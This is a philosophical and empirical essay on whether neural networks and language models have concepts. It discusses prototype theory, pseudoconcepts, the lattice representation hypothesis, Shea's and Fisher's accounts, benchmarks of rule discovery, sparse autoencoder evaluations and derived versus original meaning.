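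Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely its attributes were shared within its category. In the schematic example, B, C and D each occur in two items and A and E in one, so BC and CD score 4 while AB and DE score 3. Items with high scores tended to be those that other people had rated as the best examples, or prototypes. Chairs were at the top of the ratings for furniture and telephones at the bottom. A prototype in this sense can be a particular member rather than an average, and it is a good example partly because it has little in common with members of other categories.

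The students' lists are weaker evidence against common marks than they may seem. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining attribute, and their judges could not add attributes that no student had listed. People may also sort by a mark that they cannot put into words. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* gives more direct evidence that people sort by resemblance. It reanalysed earlier data and found that whether people accepted an item as a member depended largely on whether its typicality passed a threshold. The deviations were systematic, and some came from unfamiliar items and from associations unrelated to membership. If people sort furniture in roughly this way, it would be unfair to deny a network the concept of furniture for doing the same.

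### Even numbers that seem more even than others

People also give graded ratings to categories whose members certainly do share a common feature. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated two of Rosch's experiments, adding odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures to categories such as fruit and vehicles. People rated some members of every category as better examples than others, and were faster to confirm that the better examples were members. In a third experiment, new participants judged that being an odd number was not a matter of degree, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

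Graded ratings therefore cannot show that a concept lacks a defining mark. Armstrong and colleagues sketch a theory that would explain the results. In this theory, a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognizing members quickly, and the ratings reflect only the recognition procedure. They also argue that lists of features are too poor to describe mental categories in general.

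Educated adults tend to judge 400 a better example of an even number than 798. In *Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality*, Walkington, Cooper and colleagues (2018) suggest that this is because people encounter 400 more often. They asked students and mathematicians to rate how common various numbers and shapes were in everyday life, and how likely each one's mathematical properties were to hold for others. The students mostly gave similar ratings on both questions. The mathematicians distinguished between them because they recognized that familiar examples can have special properties. The equilateral triangle, for example, has special properties that make it a poor guide to triangles in general. What counts as typical therefore depends on what the thinker wants to do with the category, so a single centroid cannot represent what is typical for every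 purpose.

Resemblance can also override a rule that a person knows. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), some educated adults sorted 798 as an odd number, and many did not classify triangles with three unequal sides as triangles. People made such errors without time pressure, even when they could state the full definition. An occasional error by a network therefore does not prove that it lacks the rule. However, a person who knows the rule can correct the answer by dividing 798 by two, while a network that relied only on resemblance to familiar even numbers could not.

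### The pet fish problem

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raise a different objection to prototypes in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996). People can form endlessly many complex concepts, so a complex concept must get its content from its parts. Prototypes do not combine this way. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish might be a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish.

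A space with two coordinates shows the difficulty. The first coordinate is +1 for living indoors and −1 for outdoors, and the second is +1 for living in water and −1 for on land. A typical pet is at (1, −1) and a typical fish is at (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0), which is halfway between indoors and outdoors and halfway between water and land. The goldfish is at (1, 1). It can easily be identified by two conditions, since it is the only one of these animals above 0 on both coordinates.

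Two earlier papers, to which Fodor and Lepore were responding, suggested that prototypes fail to combine only in relatively exotic cases. A defender of prototypes could also say that people learn what pet fish are like by seeing goldfish, not by working it out from "pet" and "fish". That seems right about their colour and size, which no rule could extract from the two words. But someone who had never seen a pet fish would still know that it must be both a pet and a fish, and the prototypes do not explain how.

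The argument shows that an average leaves out something a thinker needs to combine concepts freely. It does not show that every concept has features that all its members share, and Fodor himself thought that hardly any words have definitions.

### Pseudoconcepts

A person can pick out exactly the right things without using the criterion that defines them. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called such a grouping a pseudoconcept. In experiments described in *Thought and Language* (1934), children grouped wooden blocks of different colours, shapes and sizes. A child who was shown a yellow triangle and had to find the blocks that belonged with it might choose every triangle, as could an adult with the concept of a triangle. Vygotsky thought the child was often only choosing blocks that looked like the sample.

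He also explained why people rarely notice the difference. Children learn words that adults already apply to certain things, so a child and an adult can understand each other when they talk about triangles, even though they think about them differently. A text-only model also learns its words from people who already have the concepts, so it would agree with them about most cases whether it had the concept or only a pseudoconcept.

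The node that checks a number's final digit is right about every whole number in decimal notation, because ten is divisible by two. People use the same shortcut, but many can also explain what evenness is. One way to test whether a network has only the shortcut is to use numbers for which the shortcut fails. In base three, 4 is "11" and 5 is "12", so the node would count 4 as odd and 5 as even. Someone who understands evenness as divisibility by two can get these right after learning the notation. A network that gets them wrong may only be bad at base three, so the experimenter should first check that it can convert the numbers.

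Researchers could also change the part of an activation that encodes the final digit while keeping the encoded quantity the same. A network that relied on the digit would then change its answer, much as MolmoBot's pattern for the phase of its task changed when researchers froze the arm. Another test is whether the network can infer what follows from evenness. It might label 798 even but fail to infer that 798 dancers can form pairs with nobody left over. If steering along the evenness direction changed only the network's use of the word "even" and not its answer about the dancers, the direction would represent the label more than the property.

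No finite number of tests can rule out every pseudoconcept, because some other rule will always agree with "divisible by two" on all the numbers tested. This is also true when testing people, but their misunderstandings are easier to predict than a network's.

### The lattice representation hypothesis

A direction with a threshold looks like a promising common denominator, because everything has a position along the direction but only members are past the threshold. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models encode categories by combining many such directions.

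The proposal borrows from Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical theory that starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the attributes are all those the objects share and the objects are all those that have every one of those attributes. Suppose the table contains an eagle that flies and hunts, a dove that only flies and a wolf that only hunts. The eagle and the dove, paired with "flies", form a formal concept. So does the eagle alone, paired with "flies" and "hunts". The eagle alone, paired only with "flies", is not a formal concept, because the dove also flies.

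The definition therefore includes what the members have in common. Requiring more attributes can never add objects, which is similar to a rule in Kant's handbook that the more things a concept applies to, the less content it has. Xiong does not discuss Kant or Rand, and the parallels are an outsider's reading of the construction.

To move from the table to latent space, Xiong gives each attribute a direction d and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its point lies past the threshold, and a category with several attributes is the region past all their thresholds. Birds of prey, for example, would be past the thresholds for both "flies" and "hunts". The direction comes from labelled examples:

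d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids of the objects with and without the attribute. The matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ measure how much each group varies around its centroid, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula starts from the difference between the centroids but gives less weight to directions in which members of the same group vary a lot. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups' average scores.

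This correction makes the rule for even numbers work over a much wider range. When we compared 2, 4, 6 and 8 with 1, 3, 5 and 7, the difference between the centroids was (1, 2), and the nearest-centroid rule failed on 2 and 7. Size has a variance of 5 within each group, while evenness does not vary. If λ is 0.1, the direction is (1/10.1, 2/0.1), or about (0.1, 20), so evenness almost completely determines the score. The new rule sorts every number correctly up to 206. At 207, size is large enough to outweigh evenness despite its small weight, so the rule counts 207 as even. Someone who tested the rule only on numbers below 200 would find no errors and would mistake this pseudoconcept for the concept of an even number.

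Xiong tested the hypothesis on five domains of WordNet, a database that arranges English words under broader ones, such as "dog" under "animal". The domains were animals, plants, food, events and cognition. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a list of yes-or-no attributes for each domain, such as whether an animal flies or lays eggs, and filled in the table. Each object's point was the average of a model's last-layer activations for its name and synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". Xiong then checked how well the directions and thresholds recovered the table.

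In a second test, Xiong used the objects' positions along all the attribute directions to predict which categories fall under which. A category scores highly as a subcategory of another if it is strong on the attributes that the other is strong on. Both tests used the F1 score, which falls when a method accepts non-members and also when it misses members. A perfect score is 100. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a method based on centroids for comparison:

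| Domain | Attributes, centroids | Attributes, directions | Hierarchy, centroids | Hierarchy, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 63.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 63.3 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 68.1 | 80.1 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 63.9 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 68.4 | 75.0 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

The directions also did better in the two other models that Xiong compared in this way, except on the hierarchy of plants in Mistral 7B, where the centroids scored 60.5 and the directions 57.1. The general advantage makes sense because Xiong's formula corrects for variation within categories, and Abrahao found that most of the variation in language models' activations is of this kind.

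The evidence for the hypothesis is how well the recovered attributes and hierarchy match the ones in the test data, not the existence of a lattice. A lattice is an ordering in which any set of concepts has a broadest concept below all of them and a narrowest one above all of them. Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce a lattice, but so does any table of yes-or-no answers, even one filled in at random.

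The match is only partial, because a common mark in Kant's sense is true of every member, and scores of around 80 leave many errors, though some of these may be GPT-4o's. Because GPT-4o chose the attributes and supplied the answers, the first test measures agreement with another language model's description of the world. WordNet is a more independent standard for the hierarchy, and the scores there are lower.

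A more serious problem is that Xiong's formula for scoring combined categories seems to contradict the definition of them. Xiong defines the combination of two categories as the region that satisfies the conditions of both, which is what "pet fish" requires. But Xiong scores candidates by taking the smaller of the two categories' values on each attribute. For the typical pet at (1, −1) and the typical fish at (−1, 1), this gives (−1, −1), an animal that lives outdoors and on land. Taking the larger values would give the goldfish at (1, 1).

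In a test with 200 pairs of categories from each domain, it still ranked WordNet's answers higher than a method based on averages did. But the examples Xiong lists look more like words with similar meanings than like combinations. For "horse" and "zebra", the top results include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. For "eagle" and "falcon", they include "bird of prey", which is broader than either. Finding a broader category for two narrower ones worked better. "Dog" and "wolf" led to "predator", "animal" and "canine", although "wild" and "pet" were also on the list.

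It is also unclear what the axes measure. An axis that separates animals that fly from animals that do not is a common denominator in Rand's sense only if positions along it reflect flight. It might instead reflect a mixture of having feathers, being small and being called a bird, which would sort most animals correctly. Results for bats, penguins and ostriches would help distinguish these possibilities, but Xiong reports averages over whole domains. Xiong also did not test how changing activations affects the models' output. If moving "penguin" across the threshold for flight made a model write that penguins escape seals by flying away, that would be evidence that the model uses the axis to represent flight.

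## From detecting a pattern to thinking with a concept

A network could represent flight perfectly and still use that representation only to sort birds. Someone who has the concept of flight can also wonder whether a flightless bird would survive on an island with foxes. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this ability. Healthy adults pass all of them, while rats and language models have mixed results.

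### Recombining thoughts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the best-known test, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any other property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about. For example, someone who can think that Layla loves Rishi must also be able to think that Rishi loves Layla and, if they can think about the woman next door, that Layla loves her. Evans made an exception for properties that could not sensibly apply, so the test does not require anyone to be able to think that Tuesday is soluble.

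A rat's map of its surroundings is not enough for thinking with concepts. Shea explains in *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) that the map consists of place cells, each of which fires at a particular location, and that the links between the cells match the layout of the locations. The rat can use the map to work out new routes. But the map relates places only to other places, so it cannot represent that one burrow is older than another.

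A language model that only added up feature directions could not represent who loves whom, because the directions for "Layla", "loves" and "Rishi" have the same sum in any order. Current language models avoid this by keeping a separate activation for each token and using components called attention heads to copy information between them. For example, an attention head can add "red" to the activation for "car" in "the tyre on the red car" and to the activation for "tyre" in "the red tyre on the car".

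This design allows the kind of recombination that Evans required. It is harder to show that a particular model can recombine everything it represents, because his constraint covers every combination and experiments can only test a sample of them.

### Thinking about absent things

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds a second requirement, stimulus-independence. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she argues that a thinker with concepts can recombine them without directly encountering the things they represent. A gardener does this when she sits indoors in January and wonders whether lavender would survive by the north wall. A smoke detector can't, because it responds only to smoke that has reached it.

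The rat does better here than on the generality constraint. Its place cells also fire when it is away from the locations they represent, as its brain runs through possible routes before it chooses one. Shea (2022) points out in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices* that participants in experiments on concepts usually respond to something in front of them. Such experiments therefore tend to miss this kind of use.

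Whether a text-only model passes this test depends on what counts as the stimulus. If the stimulus is the lavender plant, the model never encounters it, so everything the model writes about lavender is independent of the stimulus. If the stimulus is the prompt, a lavender feature that activated only at the word "lavender" would depend on its stimulus as much as a smoke detector depends on smoke.

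A model can also bring up something its prompt does not mention. Asked what to plant in a dry, sunny border, it may suggest lavender. Beckmann and Queloz also report that researchers at Anthropic found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) for planning the structure of a poem. Such a plan has to represent something about lines the model has not yet written. These processes still start with a prompt. Human thoughts often do too, but a person, unlike the model, can also start thinking about lavender without being asked.

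### Shea's plug-and-play account

Shea wants to explain how a concept can take part in abstract reasoning and also draw on a person's memories, images and feelings. In his example, someone might decide to visit Paris by reasoning that it is the capital of France and that they want to see every capital in Europe. Or they might picture the streets and cafés and find the idea of going appealing.

In Shea's theory, a concept is a label in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. The label for Paris, for example, can combine with other labels to form the thought "Paris is the capital of France". It also gives access to what the person knows about Paris, including information in special-purpose systems for vision, movement, emotion, value and spatial layout. Shea therefore compares a concept to a plug-and-play device with a plug at each end, one for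 general reasoning and one for the special-purpose systems.

In one of his examples, a shopper wonders whether a chair will fit in the car. He rotates it in his imagination, judges that it will fit if the legs go in first, and decides to buy it. He passes the test because the result of the imagined rotation becomes a thought that he can combine with others, such as one about the price. The rat also runs simulations, but as far as anyone knows it has no general-purpose labels that would let it use the results to reason about anything else.

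Patients with brain damage provide some evidence that the label is separate from the stored information. People with semantic dementia lose the information, and may be unable to name a cup they are shown or say what it is for. People with semantic aphasia still have much of the information but have trouble selecting and using it. They do better with cues, are easily distracted, and may confuse things that merely go together, such as squirrels and nuts. The two conditions are associated with damage to different parts of the brain.

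This supports a distinction between storing knowledge and controlling its use. It leaves open which of the two should be called a "concept", and many psychologists use the word for the stored information.

Experiments on learning new categories also fit the two-ended picture. People can search deliberately for a rule based on one or two features, such as "long neck and no spots", but they do this worse when another task occupies their working memory. They can also learn a category automatically from many features at once. Distraction has little effect on this kind of learning, but people need feedback soon after each answer. Automatic learning is more like sorting by a centroid than applying a definition.

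### Fisher's objection to concepts in language models

The philosopher Sarah Fisher uses this theory to argue that language models lack concepts, and her main example is lavender. Fisher's argument, in *Distinctively Human*, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A genuine concept must be able to plug into special-purpose systems and bring their information together.
2. Language models have no sensory or motor systems. They cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they cannot simulate doing so either.
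3. They also seem to have nothing like a long-term memory of facts about lavender. They generate a probable continuation of each prompt afresh, and it expresses facts only because human writing does.
4. Language models therefore fail the test for having concepts.

The third premise is the weakest. Researchers have located some of the machinery that stores facts in these models, though Fisher describes their inner workings as a black box. In a simplified version that Beckmann and Queloz explain, one node represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents being in San Francisco. A large weight between them stores the fact that the bridge is there, so activating the first node activates the second. In real models, both features are spread over many nodes, but interventions confirm that layers of this type supply much of the factual information. A model can recall a fact while generating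 a new sentence to express it, as people do when they speak.

The second premise is true of text-only models but not of networks that control robots. Even for text-only models, it covers only some of the systems Shea has in mind. He counts the brain's map of space as a special-purpose system and notes that similar structures represent social rank. The circular representation of weekdays that Mistral 7B uses to answer questions about dates may be another example. A text-only model's representation of Monday might therefore have a special-purpose system to plug into, even if its representation of lavender can't call up a smell.

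Shea replies in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* by questioning the first premise. He agrees that current chatbots do not think in the hybrid way he describes in people, and he regards this as a deep difference. But a feature can be important to human thought without being necessary for having concepts. He says "concept" is a theoretical term that researchers can define in more than one way.

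A demanding definition of a concept could require a system to have rich stores of information, working memory, a shared space that brings together different kinds of information, and control over its own attention. A less demanding one could require only the ability to combine representations freely. Under the second definition, young children, some animals and some computer systems might have concepts, but concepts alone would not be enough for the powerful forms of inference that people have.

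Even free recombination might not be necessary for having concepts. Shea began by pointing to the representations that people use in deliberation rather than by defining concepts. If those representations didn't recombine freely, he would revise his theory instead of concluding that people have no concepts.

This reply shows that the argument doesn't prove language models have no concepts, but it is consistent with most of what Fisher wanted to say about them. On both views, a text-only model can't imagine how lavender would look by the front door. The remaining disagreement is over whether the word "concept" should be reserved for thinkers who can.

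### Conceptual understanding as unification

Beckmann and Queloz require much less. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". To predict text well, a model has to treat "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the iconic 'International Orange' bridge" as descriptions of the same thing, so training favours a single feature for both. That feature then activates related features, just as a feature for cats activates features for being a mammal and being furry. Many philosophers hold that understanding a concept largely means mastering such connections. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that features are functionally analogous to human concepts and give a model what they call "conceptual understanding".

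There is good evidence for unification, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But unification alone would not meet the generality constraint, because a feature could respond to every description of a bridge and still play a part in only a few thoughts about that bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual understanding from knowing facts and from grasping a principle that connects many facts. Their main example of a principle comes from a small network that researchers trained to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 comes to 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. At first, the network memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it started getting nearly all the new ones right.

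The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It adds two angles using formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer scores 1, the maximum. With k = 1, the numbers next to it score 0.998, which leaves little margin. With k = 40, for example, they score only −0.61, but a number 65 steps away now scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0.39 for its neighbours and 0.11 for the number 65 steps away. A number 3 steps away still gets 1.91, so more frequencies are useful, and the network used five.

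This looks more like grasping a rule than recognizing familiar sums. But Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about larger models, which usually combine many separate mechanisms, most of which could not solve the problem alone. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92 while others work out its final digits, and together they produce 95. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by favouring sports in general, while another responds to the name by favouring basketball.

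Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people have to look for simple principles because their working memory cannot hold a thousand rules of thumb. A language model has no such limit. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's understanding is very different from a person's, but that simplicity may not be necessary for every kind of understanding. On Shea's account, the difference matters more, because working memory, whose limits force people to simplify, is also where their concepts combine.

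The difference also affects what a test can show, because a model that gets the right answers through many partial mechanisms may fail on a case that looks easy to anyone who knows the principle. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that the successes and failures of current models are unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that they may reveal parts of what people mean by "concept" that earlier research on children, animals and patients had largely missed.

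### Association and inference

Thinking with a concept also involves moving from one thought to another. A person who infers from last night's rain that the ground is wet has a reason for the conclusion, whereas going from the thought of salt to the thought of pepper takes only an association. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they think only by association.

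Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish inferences from associations by how the transition can be changed. Someone who infers from rain that the ground is wet should give up that inference on learning that a roof kept the ground dry. But no argument will stop salt from bringing pepper to mind. Changing that association takes something like repeated experience of one without the other. Gottlieb and colleagues claim that a language model's transitions can be changed only in the ways that associations can.

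One theory of inference they discuss casts doubt on this conclusion. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that a transition is an inference if it follows a formal rule built into the system, such as "if F then G; F; therefore G". The system may have this rule even if errors usually prevent the system from following it.

Some language models seem to be in a similar position. Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments that found a circuit for the logical form of an argument, along with other mechanisms that respond to its content and often override the circuit. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruit. Content also interferes with logic in people, and Shea attributes this to the second plug.

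The circuit does not settle whether the model infers, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require the states involved to have a sentence-like structure, and it is unclear whether activations do. Cameron Buckner's theory treats inference as a refined form of association. If he is right, a model's thinking could be both associative and inferential.

### Deriving concepts from descriptions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models get from a description to a concept, using a reverse dictionary task in which the model reads a description and must supply the word. Each prompt gave example descriptions paired with their words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned from the examples lasted only for that prompt.

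LLaMA3-70B, an openly available model trained only to predict text, gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24. Further examples hardly helped. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and larger ones generally did better. Scrambling the words of a description affected the answers, which suggests that the models used the description's structure as well as its vocabulary.

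In a variation, one example paired the test description with a wrong answer, such as a capital letter or a random word. When this was the only example, LLaMA3-70B copied the wrong answer. As Xu and colleagues added correct examples describing other things, the model increasingly gave the right word, so it was not just looking up the matching description in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues then measured how similar the activations for different concepts were, and checked whether the pattern of similarities stayed the same as the examples changed. The pattern with one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern with 120 examples, and with 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. As the number of examples grew, the relations among concepts came to depend little on which examples the prompt contained.

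These relations also matched human judgments fairly well. A prototype method placed 90.6% of objects in the same broad categories as people did. On 48 of 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, the correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5. The model did less well at picking the odd one out of three objects, agreeing with people's choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, the highest achievable score is about 67.7%. The model had most trouble when people had relied on colour or texture.

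The experiments don't establish whether models think with these representations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model does not necessarily use them when it writes ordinary text. Models whose similarity patterns were closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83, but larger size and more training might account for both. Steering could help distinguish these explanations. If changing a model's representation of "moon" changed its answers about tides, that would be evidence that the model reasons with that representation.

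The task also required no new concepts, because a model that names the moon from a description already had the word "moon" and probably a representation to go with it.

### Applying a criterion and finding one

Using a concept and working out a new one are different abilities, as Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of searching it. Both could then find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about. But if both received reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different network, one might make a new map while the other kept using the old one. Questions about the first map, however difficult, would not have revealed this difference.

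Categories work the same way. In another of Wu's examples, a device may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, in any combination, and one of six rules determines whether it belongs to a category:

- It has a trigger and a charge.
- It has a trigger or a gate, and also a charge.
- It has a trigger and no shield.
- It has a trigger or a gate, and no shield.
- It has a charge and no shield.
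- It has at least two of the following: trigger, gate and charge.

Suppose a system has been using the first rule and now has to find the rule for a new category. It learns that the category includes a device with a gate, a shield and a charge but no trigger. Only the second and last rules allow this. It then learns that the category excludes a device with a trigger and a gate but no shield or charge. This eliminates the last rule, so the second must be right. The system can now classify the other 14 possible devices without having seen them.

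A different system might apply any of the six rules perfectly once someone states it, but be unable to work out the rule from examples. Wu claims that successfully applying a supplied rule does not show that a system could have found it. He does not dismiss the ability to apply a supplied rule. Most people learned what an even number is from a teacher, and they still have the concept.

Choosing useful examples and retaining a learned rule also need their own evidence. A system that learns well from the examples it is given may be bad at choosing which ones to ask for. If it kept asking about the device with none of the four parts, it would learn nothing, because that device fails all six rules. A system may also find the right rule and then lose it when its memory is cleared.

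Wu applies these distinctions to the evidence that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence of recognition. The circuit for clock addition is evidence that the network can apply a procedure, even to sums outside the 30% of possible pairs used in training. But the network acquired that procedure during training, and the experiment does not show that the finished network could work out a different operation from a few examples. The same limit applies to Othello-GPT, which learned to track one board but showed no sign that it could learn another game from a list of that game's moves.

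### Finding new rules and constructions

The ARC tests come closer to measuring whether a system can find a rule. In the earlier versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In some successful entries, a language model proposed programs, and other software checked them against the examples. Wu therefore credits the ability to the whole system, not to the model alone.

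ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive environments without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. It therefore tests how well the player chooses informative observations, which the earlier versions did not test.

The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that, at launch, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

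These scores are strong evidence that current systems can find rules that nobody has given them. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the setup around a model still affects how well it finds such rules. The scores provide little evidence about text-only models, since leading commercial models usually learn from images too.

In one example from mathematics, the solver had to invent something more complicated than the rule of a small game. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns networks of constraints in which choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one permitted value for each variable linked to it. It states that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) to distinguish networks in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from networks in which hardly any can. If the conjecture is true, a standard technique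 called semidefinite programming is the best general approach to a range of other problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018).

Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, and a formal version for the proof checker Lean. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. If so, the system did more than apply a criterion acquired from people. A pseudoconcept is also an unlikely explanation, because a proof has to cover every case, not only the ones someone tested.

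Gottlieb and colleagues have a possible answer to this kind of evidence, which is that a task may require inferences that the thinker doesn't make. When a person sees an object, for example, their visual system infers its distance and shape, but the person doesn't make those inferences. Similarly, parts of a language model might make inferences that the model as a whole does not.

The comparison is weaker for a proof than for vision. People cannot inspect the steps by which their visual system works out the shape of a cup, or use those steps in other reasoning. The steps of a proof are written out, and later steps depend on earlier ones, which is much closer to how people deliberate. However, a reader cannot tell from the proof alone whether the system that produced it relied on a few reusable concepts or on thousands of partial mechanisms.

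## Whether the designer or the system fixes what a pattern means

An image classifier that sorts photographs of garden plants might have one node in its last layer for each category. A separate text file assigns each node a word, such as "lavender" for node 1 and "sage" for node 2, and the program prints the word for the most active node. If someone swaps these two words in the file, the program will label lavender as sage. The network itself is unchanged, so the same photographs produce the same activations, and node 1 still responds to lavender.

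Swapping the labels before training would make no real difference either. Suppose a designer trains two copies of the network on the same photographs in the same order. For the second copy, she swaps the lavender and sage labels and also swaps the starting weights of nodes 1 and 2. Training then makes the same corrections to both copies, except that nodes 1 and 2 trade corrections, so the earlier layers end up identical.

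What the network learns therefore depends on how the designer groups the photographs, not on the words she chooses as labels. If she gave lavender and sage the same label, the training program would never correct the network for confusing them, and the network might not learn to tell them apart.

### Where people come in

People can affect what a pattern tracks, or only what others call it:

- Designers choose the training data, the labels and the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve. These choices help determine what the patterns track.
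- Researchers choose the examples that define a probe. This picks out one direction among countless others but leaves the network as it was.
- Researchers name the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, or have a language model name them. The name changes neither the network nor the direction, so it can simply be wrong.

Most evaluations of feature interpretability begin with a one-sentence description of each feature, then check the description by testing whether a language model can use it to predict when the feature activates in new text, as Paulo and Belrose explain in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). A feature may therefore score badly only because its description is poor.

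Good scores can mislead too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on networks that had learned nothing. (Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.) They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and the random networks. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage had activated the feature.

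In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to nearly chance in a control where each word got a new random list of numbers every time it occurred. Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has the sort of structure autoencoders detect, and that random networks preserve or even sharpen it. A random network that always starts with the same numbers for "lavender" can give an autoencoder a "lavender" feature without having learned anything about the plant.

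Training did make a difference that these scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that activates only on "lavender" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy does not prove abstraction, though, because the control had it too.

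Some other scoring methods do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used two image collections to compare trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The trained autoencoders scored clearly higher under methods that matched features to annotated concepts, but the untrained one scored highest under another method.

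Heap and colleagues' result shows that a fitting name for a feature is weak evidence that a network has learned a category, though they do not conclude that the features of trained networks are meaningless. Interventions like those on Othello-GPT are better evidence, because a network with random weights has no skill at Othello for an intervention to redirect.

### Derived and original meaning

A network might learn and use a pattern that still means something only to people. An encyclopedia's entry on lavender is about lavender because people wrote it and can read it. Philosophers call this derived meaning. A gardener's thought that her lavender needs pruning seems to have what they call original meaning, because it is about the lavender whether or not anyone else interprets it.

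Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that running a program is never enough for original meaning. He imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers make sense to people outside, but the man has no idea what they are about. Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle thinks certain brain processes do produce original meaning, so his argument allows that a machine with the same causal powers could have it too.

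In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a much simpler machine as his example, a US drinks machine with a device for accepting quarters that he calls a two-bitser. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state, Q, that its owners take to mean "this is a quarter". Some metal slugs also put it into Q. The owners call this a mistake, but the same physical laws explain both responses. According to Dennett, only the intentions of the device's designers, builders, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

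Suppose someone ships the two-bitser to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal as US quarters. If a drinks company there chooses it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then Q means "this is a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter counts as a slug. The mechanism hasn't changed, just as it didn't when the label file was swapped.

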